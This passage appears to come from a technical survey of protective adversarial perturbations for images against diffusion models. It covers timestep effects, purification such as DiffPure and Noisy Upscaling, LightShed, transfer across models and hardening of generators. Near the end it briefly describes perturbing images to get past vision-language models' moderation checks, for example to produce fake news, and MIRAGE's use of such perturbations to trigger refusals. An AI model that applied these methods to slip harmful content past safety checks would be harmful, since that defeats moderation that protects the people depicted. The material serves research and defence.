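| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| AdvDM, lowering the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Score distillation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Score distillation, lowering the loss | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
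| PhotoGuard, end-to-end | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Average of the six attacks | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The full method recovers the quality of ordinary training on clean images, but the timestep limit contributes little to this. On its own, the limit helps against the two attacks that raise the denoising loss, barely changes the result for the encoder attack, and worsens the results for the other three. The average over the six attacks therefore rises only from 0.21 to 0.22.

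Training on fewer timesteps does not by itself explain the three declines, because the same limit improved learning from clean images, from 0.46 to 0.50. Perturbations that lower the loss must therefore still do harm above t = 600, and apparently more there than over the full range. One plausible reason is that they change the coarse structure of the latent, which is all the denoiser can still detect at large t.

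Even for AdvDM, the timestep explanation accounts for only part of the damage. AdvDM lowers the similarity by 0.36 with ordinary training and still lowers it by 0.25 when training uses only t ≥ 600, although the loss curves barely move at high timesteps. A higher minimum timestep helps more. On the smaller set of ten unusual objects, the gap between clean and AdvDM images was 0.34 with ordinary training, 0.23 with t ≥ 600 and 0.11 with t ≥ 700. But with t ≥ 700 the model also learned less from clean images, which scored 0.39 instead of 0.44.

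Styborski and colleagues say a hard limit is the best way to favour large timesteps, but one of their alternatives looks at least as good. When they drew t with a probability proportional to t⁴, clean images scored 0.47 and AdvDM images 0.27. About 8% of those draws still fall below t = 600, so a little training at small timesteps evidently does not do much harm.

The same pattern appeared with other kinds of fine-tuning on the ten objects. With LoRA, limiting training to t ≥ 600 raised the score for clean images from 0.35 to 0.47 and lowered the average for perturbed images from 0.27 to 0.24. With CustomDiffusion, a smaller relative of DreamBooth that trains the cross-attention weights, the same limit raised the clean score from 0.30 to 0.37 and lowered the perturbed average from 0.25 to 0.21. Training at high noise levels therefore helped the models learn an object but did not, on average,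 help them avoid the perturbations.

The limit's effect may also depend on what the network predicts. In a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that predicts noise, the limit raised the score for AdvDM images from 0.10 to 0.20. In a version that predicts velocity, a mixture of noise and image, the score went from 0.25 to 0.24. However, the score in the velocity version could have improved only slightly, because even clean images scored just 0.28.

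### The mask and the timestep limit together

The mask, which removes the background's share of the gradient, works against all six attacks. PGD gives every pixel the same budget, and the usual objectives add up errors over the whole latent, so a perturbation covers the background as much as the object. On clean images, textual inversion lowers the loss mainly inside the object's region. On perturbed images, Styborski and colleagues found that it lowered the loss inside and outside by the same proportion, so the new word was also being fitted to the background.

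Without JPEG compression, adding a timestep limit to the mask surprisingly lowered the score. On the ten objects, a mask widened by 16 pixels averaged 0.44 over the six attacks, compared with 0.33 when combined with a limit of t ≥ 500 and 0.29 with t ≥ 600. Styborski and colleagues suspect that restricting both the region and the timesteps leaves too little to learn from. But clean images scored 0.46 with the same mask under either limit, so a shortage of training signal can't be the main reason. More likely, several of the perturbations do more harm per training step at large t.

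After JPEG compression, the limit raises the score for all six attacks in the table. The largest gain is for the encoder attack, from 0.33 to 0.44, compared with a gain of only 0.02 without compression. The limit raises the score of compressed clean images by just 0.02, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding what remains of the perturbation.

When JPEG compression and the mask are already applied, the timestep limit adds almost nothing. The two together average 0.45, against 0.46 for the full method, which also uses a wider mask and a lower limit of t ≥ 500. On the ten objects, with the same wide mask, the scores are 0.43 without the limit and 0.45 with it. Clean images scored 0.44 in one set of runs and 0.46 in another, so differences this small mean little.

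### JPEG compression

JPEG compression works best of the three parts on its own, and it does not use a timestep. It splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of cosine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding finer patterns more coarsely. Most adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine patterns, so the rounding destroys much of them.

Styborski and colleagues compared the perturbed images with the originals pixel by pixel. Before compression, most changes were close to the upper or lower limit of the budget, as expected from a method that uses only the gradient's sign. After strong compression, the differences formed a single bell-shaped peak around zero. The remaining differences are mostly rounding errors, which do far less damage than a pattern optimized by PGD.

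Compression also brought the frequency spectra of the perturbed latents closer to those of clean ones, whether the attack had added high-frequency power or removed it. This may explain why the timestep limit helps only after compression. If compression removes the coarse changes to the latent, the remaining perturbation is closer to scattered noise, and the noise at large t covers it.

Compression worsens results on clean images, by an amount that varies with the model. The similarity fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on CustomConcept101 and from 0.44 to 0.41 on the ten objects. On SDXL, a larger model in the same family, it fell from 0.35 to 0.22.

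### Purification and the choice of t*

The standard purification method comes from research on classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to a suspicious image up to a timestep t* and then runs the sampler from t* back to 0. The procedure is nearly the same as SDEdit, but the aim is to change the image as little as possible.

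t* has to be large enough for the noise to cover the perturbation, or the sampler will reproduce it. But if t* is too large, the noise also covers the content, and the sampler generates a different picture.

Nie and colleagues support the trade-off with two theorems. One shows that the distributions of clean and perturbed images become more alike as noise increases, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is true but weak, because it holds for any two sets of images, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. It therefore doesn't show that the perturbation disappears before the content does.

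The other theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. In the notation used so far, and with high probability, the distance is at most

‖δ‖ + C₁ · √( (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ ) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/ᾱ)

Here ᾱ is the value at t*, C₁ depends on the number of pixels, and C₂ on how large the denoiser's output can get. The last two terms grow with t*, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where purification does nothing. The bound accounts for the harm of adding noise but not the benefit.

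The Gaussian factor for a stochastic sampler, multiplied by the √ᾱ from adding noise, covers both. In a direction where images have variance λ, the share of the perturbation that remains in the purified image is

λᾱ / ( 1 − ᾱ + λᾱ )

The same share of the photograph's own detail remains in that direction, and the sampler replaces the rest with detail it generates. With the usual linear schedule and t* = 100, the share is 0.08 in directions where images have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.90 where it is 1. The sampler therefore removes most of a perturbation made of fine texture, along with the real texture, but keeps most of one that resembles an ordinary difference between two pictures. A trained diffusion model can do better because it captures more about images than their variances, but it still has to replace real detail to remove a perturbation that looks like detail.

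Nie and colleagues usually got the best results with a small t*. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they used t* = 0.1, which is t = 100 on a scale of 1,000. A classifier then recognised 89.0% of clean images and 70.6% of perturbed ones. Against a different attack, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but increased it on perturbed images from 77.4% to 81.4%. As t* grew further, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy on perturbed images peaked and then fell too.

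The best t* depends on the images and the task. For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues used t* = 150. For CelebA-HQ portraits, with a budget of 16/255, they used 400 and 500, and 500 did slightly better (90.6% against 89.5% on perturbed portraits). The portrait classifier only had to decide whether a person wore glasses, which is visible even in a very noisy portrait because noise averages out over the many pixels of a large image. Someone who wants to copy a painter's brushwork needs finer detail and can't add as much noise.

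### How much the noise removes

The robustness of a purified classifier doesn't prove that purification removes the perturbation. When Nie and colleagues switched to a deterministic sampler and kept t* at 100, accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, but accuracy on perturbed images dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. If purification worked only by covering the perturbation with noise, the choice of sampler should have mattered much less.

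Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, followed this up by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. With a deterministic sampler, an attacker who knew the noise from the first stage could remove almost all of the robustness. With a stochastic sampler, much of it remained until the attacker also knew the noise from the second stage. They conclude that purification protects classifiers mainly by making the attacker's gradients unreliable, and that it can be weak at removing perturbations.

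This conclusion applies to an attacker who computes the perturbation through the purifier. Most owners of protected images attack the encoder or the denoiser instead, and an adversary purifies the result later. Their perturbations have no particular resistance to purification, so a purifier that is weak against an informed attacker may still remove them effectively.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, show how much an attacker can gain by taking the purifier into account. The gradient can vanish or explode on its way through the many denoiser calls, so they add a loss at intermediate timesteps:

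maximise E_t [ w(t) · d( x_t, x′_t ) ]

Here x_t is the noisy image as noise is added up to t*, x′_t is the image at the same noise level during denoising, d is a distance, and w(t) is a weight. The attack pushes x_t and x′_t apart, so the purifier fails to return to the image it started from. The algorithm saves memory the same way DIA does.

The attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 46.9%, below the roughly 65% that the best attack-resistant classifiers reach without a diffusion purifier. On ImageNet, accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 40.9% to 28.1%.

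Kang and colleagues also tested at which timesteps to apply the intermediate loss. They kept the number of timesteps fixed and took them from the lower third of the range, from the upper third, or uniformly from the whole range. The uniform choice worked best. This agrees with the fine-tuning results, where attacks that combined many timesteps often did better than those that picked a few.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because T in Kang and colleagues' paper is the length of the purifier's run, which corresponds to t* and was about 100 in their main tests on CIFAR-10. "Uniformly over timesteps" therefore means uniformly from 0 to 100, and the result doesn't show whether an attack should prefer t = 200 or t = 800. The paper also gives conflicting explanations, saying in one place that a loss at large t relieves the problem of vanishing gradients and in another that such a loss suffers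 from it. The first explanation fits better, because the sampler reaches large t first and the gradient passes back through fewer steps to reach the image.

They also found that a moderate t* was the most robust against their attack. Robustness peaks the same way in DiffPure, where a small t* is weak because it adds too little noise. Against this attack, a small t* is also weak because the short run makes the gradients easy to compute. A large t* damages clean images. It isn't automatically safer either, because the ICML 2026 study found that purification can enlarge a perturbation in its early steps.

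### Purifiers for protected images

A purifier for protected images has to preserve more detail than a classifier needs, because the adversary wants the likeness or the style. The comparison by Styborski and colleagues includes two purifiers, Regen and PDMPure, that add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model. Regen was originally a tool for removing invisible watermarks, and it ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this test. Xue and Chen based PDMPure on their finding that pixel-space diffusion models resist these perturbations. The comparison also includes AdvClean, a published program for removing adversarial noise. The table gives DINOv2 similarity on CustomConcept101 after textual inversion.

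| Preparation of the images | Clean | AdvDM | PhotoGuard, encoder | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Regen | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| JPEG | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Regen leaves clean images intact but changes perturbed ones too little to remove most of the perturbation. PDMPure removes almost all of it, so it hardly matters afterwards whether an image was perturbed, but it changes images so much that the score for clean ones falls from 0.46 to 0.25. Styborski and colleagues ran the purifiers with default or published settings, and a different t* might have given either of them a better result.

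Whether a purifier works in pixel space or latent space probably matters as much as t*. Regen adds noise only after passing the image through Stable Diffusion's encoder, which amplifies the perturbation. The noise then has to cover a large change to the latent, and the denoiser may treat that change as part of the image. This would explain why Regen has no effect against the encoder attack. A pixel-space purifier adds noise before the image is encoded, while the perturbation is still small.

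Simple compression beat all three tools, which suggests that removing these perturbations may not require a careful choice of noise level. However, the comparison was run by the group that proposed JPEG as part of its own method, and it covered only one kind of fine-tuning and one measure of likeness, DINOv2 similarity. That measure may not penalise compression artefacts that someone copying a painting would find unacceptable.

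### Tests of released protections

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on protections that artists actually use. They used simple, readily available techniques to try to imitate artists' styles from pictures protected by popular tools, some with millions of downloads, and asked people to judge the imitations. They concluded that an adversary can easily bypass all of the protections, and that the tools give artists "a false sense of security".

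One of the techniques, Noisy Upscaling, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then applies Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that generates a larger picture from a smaller one. DiffPure also adds noise and then applies a diffusion model, but the upscaler is designed to produce convincing fine detail, so it can replace the texture that the noise destroyed. This eases the trade-off for an adversary who cares how the picture looks but doesn't need every brushstroke to be original.

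The tests covered Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which depend on the denoiser and its timesteps to different degrees. The same method worked on all three, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on the timesteps at which the owner computed the perturbation.

In an appendix, Hönig and colleagues also tested newer versions of Glaze and Mist. At its strongest setting, Glaze 2.0 added perturbations that were more visible than the earlier version's, but Noisy Upscaling still removed them and allowed almost perfect imitation. The result for the later version of Mist was the same. The evidence for both is a set of example pictures, which is weaker than the user study.

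The developers of Glaze, a group at the University of Chicago, dispute how general these findings are. They write on the Glaze website that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists, and that no single test can capture it. They also concede that the original code produced better pictures than their own first reconstruction of the attack. They say they used what they learned to make Glaze 2.1 more resistant. Hönig and colleagues' appendix covers version 2.0, so it doesn't test this claim. The variation between artists is plausible, but it is limited reassurance to artists who can't tell in advance whether their own style is resistant.

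The same developers had earlier tested IMPRESS, a purifier published in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its code and found that it had little effect for artists other than well-known historical ones. This is a serious objection, because a model that already knows a famous painter's style can imitate it without learning anything from the purified pictures, so the imitation succeeds whether or not the purifier works. A fair test needs artists the model doesn't know. Styborski and colleagues took a similar approach when they photographed unusual objects for their smaller set.

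Later work suggests that the upscaler isn't essential. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) uses ordinary image-to-image models to remove protections. In one case study, the image generator FLUX outperformed INSIGHT, an earlier attack on protected images, on accuracy and three measures of image quality. As general models improve at restoring detail, an adversary can add more noise without losing the image's content, so perturbations that survive today's purifiers may not survive later ones.

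LightShed avoids the choice of t* altogether. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, rely on the fact that protection tools are usually public, so anyone can run clean pictures through a tool and obtain matching pairs. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from it, to output only the perturbation. The method then subtracts this estimate from the protected picture:

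x_clean = (x + δ) − δ̂

If δ̂ is accurate, the photograph keeps its fine texture, which no method based on added noise can guarantee.

LightShed also detects whether a picture is protected. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it computes the entropy of the perturbation its network estimates and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. This presumably works because the network returns a nearly blank estimate for an unprotected picture. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy. NightShade, from the developers of Glaze, is meant to make models learn wrong associations from their training pictures.

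High detection accuracy doesn't guarantee that the cleaned pictures are as useful as the originals, though the university also describes the removal as effective. The method's main limitation is that it must be trained to recognize a tool's perturbations, so an owner may be safer using an unpublished tool or one that has changed since the training.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* attributes LightShed's success to the regularity of the perturbations that existing tools produce. These fill only a small part of the space of possible perturbations, so a network can learn to recognise them. The paper proposes making perturbations less uniform across the image and adapting their frequencies to it. An owner who concentrates on a few timesteps with strong gradients might instead make the pattern more regular, but neither the LightShed paper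 nor those on the selection methods have tested this.

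## Transfer to other models and hardening of generators

Most of the evidence on timesteps comes from Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x. These versions have nearly the same encoder and use a U-Net denoiser that usually predicts noise. Newer generators differ in all three respects. An image owner rarely knows which model an adversary will use, so a perturbation has to transfer, meaning that it also works on models it wasn't computed on.

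### Between versions of Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues computed SimAC perturbations on one version of Stable Diffusion and fine-tuned another version with DreamBooth. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which the detector found no face. The owner's version appears before the arrow and the adversary's after it.

| Prompt | 2.1 → 2.1 | 1.4 → 2.1 | 2.1 → 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
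| "a photo of sks person" | 87.07% | 70.07% | 99.86% |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 96.87% | 95.17% | 20.54% |
| "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror" | 91.90% | 79.39% | 82.72% |
| "a photo of sks person in front of eiffel tower" | 66.19% | 61.36% | 53.67% |

Perturbations made on version 1.4 lose at most 17 percentage points on version 2.1. Transfer from 2.1 to 1.4 depends heavily on the prompt. Almost every face disappears with the training prompt, but only 20.54% of the "dslr portrait" pictures have no face. The latter figure alone greatly understates the transfer.

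The comparison also lacks a test in which the owner and the adversary both use version 1.4, so the low figure may have little to do with the mismatch. *Make the Most of Everything* retested SimAC and found it much weaker on version 1.4 than on 2.1, even when both used the same version.

Changing the prompt can weaken the perturbation as much as changing the model. When the adversary kept version 2.1 but changed the rare string from "sks" to "t@t", the failure rate fell from 96.87% to 54.42% for the "dslr portrait" prompt and from 91.90% to 30.54% for the mirror prompt.

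Park and colleagues made perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned three models on the protected portraits of ten people. The table gives the same combined score of identity and face detection as their main comparison. A lower score means better protection.

| Protection | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
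| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

The perturbations reduce the score by about the same proportion on version 2.1 as on 1.5. PhotoGuard, for example, leaves 42% of the unprotected score on both. On SDXL, the three older methods have no effect, and PDM still leaves 70%.

SDXL has a different autoencoder, different text encoders and a different denoiser, so the table doesn't show which change stops the transfer. For PhotoGuard it must be the image encoder, because the attack uses no other component. The image encoder is also the most likely reason for the other methods, because most of their effect comes from attacking it.

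The choice of timestep could also affect transfer. The survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) describes work that treats the network at each timestep as a separate surrogate model. A perturbation that works at many timesteps would then work on many slightly different models, which might help it transfer to an unknown one. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the transfer tests above varied the timesteps.

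Choi and colleagues generated DiffusionGuard's perturbations on Stable Diffusion Inpainting, tested them on version 2 of that model, and report better transfer than for any other method they compared. Attacking at t = T has an advantage for transfer because every generator begins sampling from almost pure noise, whereas an intermediate timestep such as 720 can correspond to different noise levels in different models.

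### Predicting a velocity instead of noise

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are rectified-flow models. They count t from 0 to 1 and mix the image and the noise along a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε

The network predicts the velocity v = ε − z_0, the direction from the image to the noise. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, use the resulting estimate of the clean latent, z_t − t · v̂, where v̂ is the predicted velocity. The matching estimate of the noise is z_t + (1 − t) · v̂. An error in the velocity therefore becomes (1 − t) times as large in the noise, which gives

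‖ v̂ − v ‖² = ‖ ε̂ − ε ‖² / (1 − t)²

So the velocity loss is the noise loss multiplied by a weight that grows with t. The weight is 1.2 at t = 0.1, 4 at t = 0.5, 25 at t = 0.8 and 100 at t = 0.9.

The Gaussian assumption used for the noise loss also shows how a perturbation affects the velocity loss. If the perturbation shifts the latent by Δ in a direction where natural latents have variance λ, the ideal network's velocity error changes by

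t / ( t² + λ · (1 − t)² ) · Δ

The table compares how much the two errors change per unit of latent change, in directions where the latents have a standard deviation of 1 or 0.1.

| t | Noise error, SD 1 | Velocity error, SD 1 | Noise error, SD 0.1 | Velocity error, SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
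| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

As t approaches 1, the change in the noise error goes to zero, but the change in the velocity error goes to 1. The finding that a perturbation barely changes the loss at high noise levels therefore doesn't apply to velocity models.

A velocity model's loss has large gradients at large t because its target, ε − z_0, contains the perturbed latent. Near t = 1 the network's output hardly depends on the image. At t = 1 the loss measures only how far the perturbed latent lies from the average latent, so an attack can raise it by making the image unusual, without misleading the network. The large gradients therefore don't make the network more vulnerable at these noise levels, and they are a poor guide for attacking it. Sampling doesn't use a target, and an ideal network would generate the same picture whether it predicted noise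 or velocity.

In fine-tuning, the weights do matter because they determine which timesteps the model learns most from. Styborski and colleagues computed six perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran textual inversion on five models, using their ten unusual objects. The scores are DINOv2 similarities to the real objects, so a high score means the perturbation failed.

| Model | Clean | AdvDM | PhotoGuard, encoder | Average of six | Average of six, t ≥ 600 |
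|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| SD 1.5, rectified flow | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| SD 2.1, noise | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| SD 2.1, velocity | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| SDXL | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

AdvDM lowers the score by 0.31 on the version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that predicts noise, but by only 0.03 on the version that predicts velocity. The encoder attack works on both.

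The extra weight at large t can explain this. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, a velocity model's loss equals the noise loss divided by ᾱ_t, which makes it 1.1 times as large at t = 100 and 27 times as large at t = 800. Training therefore relies more on timesteps where AdvDM has little effect but the encoder attack still does harm. This would also explain why limiting training to t ≥ 600 brings no gain on the velocity model, since its loss already favours those timesteps.

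The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from ten objects. The velocity version also has a low clean score, and the two versions may differ in more than their targets.

Stable Diffusion 3 also draws its training timesteps unevenly, from a logit-normal distribution that favours the middle of the range. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 73% of draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75 and only 1.4% above 0.9, which offsets part of the extra weight at the noisy end. An adversary who fine-tunes with the standard settings also uses this distribution.

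The values of t aren't directly comparable either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 at t = 100 has the same ratio of image to noise as a rectified flow at t = 0.25, and t = 800 corresponds to about 0.84. An attack confined to the first tenth of Stable Diffusion 1.5's range would cover the first quarter of the rectified flow's range.

### Attacks on newer architectures

The results for the rectified-flow version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the last table seem to clearly support the timestep explanation. Limiting training to t ≥ 600 removed AdvDM's whole effect, raising the score for AdvDM images from 0.03 to 0.18, compared with 0.17 for clean images.

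However, this model learned even clean objects poorly. Styborski and colleagues suspect that reflow, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of noise and images obtained by deterministic sampling, makes it too rigid to learn new objects. Stable Diffusion 3 was not built by reflow, so the result is little evidence of how it would behave.

SPIN attacks an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3 directly. The editor changes a picture according to a written instruction and receives the source picture as a separate input. The attack works at an early sampling step, where t is large:

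1. Run the editor on the perturbed photograph for the first part of sampling.
2. Add different random noise to the result to get several neighbouring latents. Rectified flows normally sample without fresh noise, so this step includes a correction that keeps the latents at the right noise level.
3. Estimate the clean latent from each neighbour in one step, with the formula z_t − t · v̂.
4. Use PGD to move these estimates away from the latent of the edit that the original photograph would have produced.

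Comparing predicted edits avoids the velocity loss's misleading target and the need to backpropagate through the remaining sampling steps. Gu and colleagues keep the added noise fixed throughout the optimisation, which had also strengthened AdvDM in Li and colleagues' editing tests.

They tested the method on 500 pictures with a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. Two vision-language models judged whether each edit had failed, either by ignoring the instruction or by being badly degraded. With the instruction used to compute the perturbation, 90% of the edits failed on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix, an older editor that predicts noise. With five other instructions per picture, 85% and 91% failed.

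An attack at large t can therefore work on rectified flows when it has a suitable objective. But the owner had full access to the attacked editor in these tests, so the figures don't measure how well a perturbation made on an older model would work on that editor.

There is indirect evidence on that question for FLUX. Park and colleagues passed protected portraits through FLUX's image-to-image mode before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The score was 0.410 for portraits protected with PhotoGuard's encoder attack and 0.373 for those protected with PDM, close to the 0.389 for unprotected portraits. The perturbations evidently didn't seriously disrupt FLUX, or its output would have been of little use for learning a face. However, the noise that FLUX adds in this mode may have covered the perturbations before they could disrupt it.

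Replacing the U-Net with a transformer doesn't seem to give much protection by itself. In Xue and Chen's comparison, attacks on DiT, a latent transformer, clearly damaged the edits. But methods that target particular parts of the U-Net, as SimAC does with the decoder layers, need different layers to attack in a transformer.

Few-step models are distilled from ordinary diffusion models to generate a picture in one to four steps. A four-step model might run only at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An owner who knew this could attack those timesteps, and could probably backpropagate through the whole chain, which takes too much memory with 50 steps. A short chain also has fewer later steps to repair an error. Hong and colleagues found that their attacks on inversion weakened as the number of steps grew, which suggests that short chains may be easier to disrupt. However, their shortest test used 20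 steps, so applying this result to four is an extrapolation.

### Commercial editors

*MIRAGE* reports that existing protective perturbations had very low success rates on all three commercial editors tested: OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

An owner can't compute gradients through these editors, but could estimate them by submitting thousands of slightly different images. *MIRAGE* puts the cost at more than $50 per protected image. At 15 to 30 seconds per query, even 1,000 queries would take about four to eight hours.

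MIRAGE targets the moderation step of commercial editors rather than the generator. These editors check an uploaded image for prohibited content before they edit it. MIRAGE changes the image slightly so that several open image encoders and moderation models place it close to violent or sexual content. The commercial editor then refuses to edit the image, whatever the prompt. This worked in more than 88% of cases on each system. The method does not involve a timestep.

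The protection remained largely effective after ordinary image processing. Full protection against an adversary who first cleans the image with an open model is still unsolved, and an adversary can also avoid the check by editing the image with an open model.

No published test appears to measure timestep sensitivity on a current commercial editor. Outsiders can't set t in these editors, and the companies don't disclose enough about their architectures to show whether t means the same thing in each. The timestep results therefore apply to open models, and outsiders can't tell how far they hold for the editors most people use.

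### Hardening a generator

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which trains it on perturbed inputs computed against its current weights. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a version for denoisers. It adds a shift d directly to the noisy image and trains the network on

min over θ of max over d of ‖ ε_θ( √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + d, t ) − ( ε + d / √(1 − ᾱ_t) ) ‖²

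For each training image, the algorithm draws t uniformly, starts with d = 0, and takes K gradient steps of fixed length that increase the loss.

The target includes the shift d as if it were noise. If the shift comes from a perturbed image, then d = √ᾱ_t · Δ and the target becomes ε + c_t · Δ, which is what a denoiser would predict if it removed the whole perturbation as noise.

The steps have the same length at every t, but a shift d of the noisy image corresponds to a change in the clean image of 1.1 · d at t = 100 and about 5 · d at t = 800. The training therefore covers larger image perturbations at large t than at small t, where perturbations such as AdvDM's have most of their effect on the loss.

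Standard adversarial training needs K extra forward and backward passes for every weight update, so K = 3 would take about four times as much computation. The algorithm here appears to update the weights after each of the K steps. A single backward pass can then give the gradients for both the shift and the weights, which avoids most of the extra computation.

Liu and colleagues apply adversarial training to a diffusion model that purifies inputs for a classifier. Their method, ADDT, searches for perturbations that make the classifier misclassify the diffusion model's one-step reconstruction. It then reshapes them to resemble Gaussian noise and trains the diffusion model on them.

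Before ADDT training, a purifier with a stochastic sampler gave 85.94% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.27% under a strong attack. Liu and colleagues report that ADDT consistently improved robustness across samplers, attacks and datasets. But it needs a classifier and labelled images, and an image can be classified correctly without the fine detail that people expect from an image editor.

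For a latent model, a more robust encoder would probably help more than a more robust denoiser, because the encoder amplifies the perturbation before the denoiser receives it. One could train a new encoder to give a perturbed image the latent that the old encoder gives the original:

min over 𝓔_new of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η of ‖ 𝓔_new(x + δ) − 𝓔(x) ‖²

The latents of clean images would stay almost the same, so the developer wouldn't have to retrain the denoiser. The encoder would probably lose some detail, since one that discards small pixel changes may also discard real texture.

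Developers can also process each uploaded image before the model receives it. Park and colleagues measured how several kinds of processing affect protected and unprotected portraits. The table uses their score again, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but this time a high score means the processing removed the protection.

| Processing | Unprotected | PhotoGuard, encoder | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
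| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| Resizing by half, bilinear | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.176 |
| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |

Mild JPEG compression removes almost all of PhotoGuard's effect and, by this measure, doesn't harm unprotected faces. PDM keeps much more of its effect because its generator was trained on images with JPEG compression, resizing or added noise. Noisy Upscaling defeats all three protections.

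For unprotected artworks, a measure of similarity to the artist's style fell from 0.414 to 0.398 with JPEG compression and to 0.375 with resizing. These losses are small, and a developer might accept them for reasons unrelated to adversarial perturbations, such as saving storage.

### Robust generators and protective perturbations

Hardening a generator against malicious inputs also weakens the protection of people who perturb their own photographs, because the network processes a perturbation the same way regardless of who made it or why. For example, a denoiser that meets the training target ε + c_t · Δ edits a protected photograph as if the owner had never perturbed it.

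Commercial moderation has the same problem. *MIRAGE* describes concurrent work that perturbs images to get them past a vision-language model's safety checks, for example to produce fake news about real people. MIRAGE uses similar perturbations to trigger a refusal. A moderation model that ignored small pixel changes would stop both uses.

Developers also have a commercial reason to defeat the protection an owner adds to an image. A customer who uploads a protected picture sees a broken edit or an unjustified refusal, and will probably blame the product. Adversaries can also use adversarial training. *CAT* (2025) applies it to latent diffusion models to evaluate how robust protective perturbations are, instead of purifying the images first.

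The conflict is less severe for fine-tuning if the developer hardens only the denoiser. A denoiser that treats the perturbation as noise can still learn it during fine-tuning, which is what the owner wants. But hardening the encoder makes Δ small, which weakens protection against both editing and fine-tuning.

A developer who wanted both robustness and respect for owners could check uploads for known protective perturbations and refuse to edit those images. LightShed's high detection rate suggests this is feasible for perturbations made by public tools such as NightShade. This safeguard would depend on the developer's cooperation and would not stop adversaries who run an open model on their own computers.
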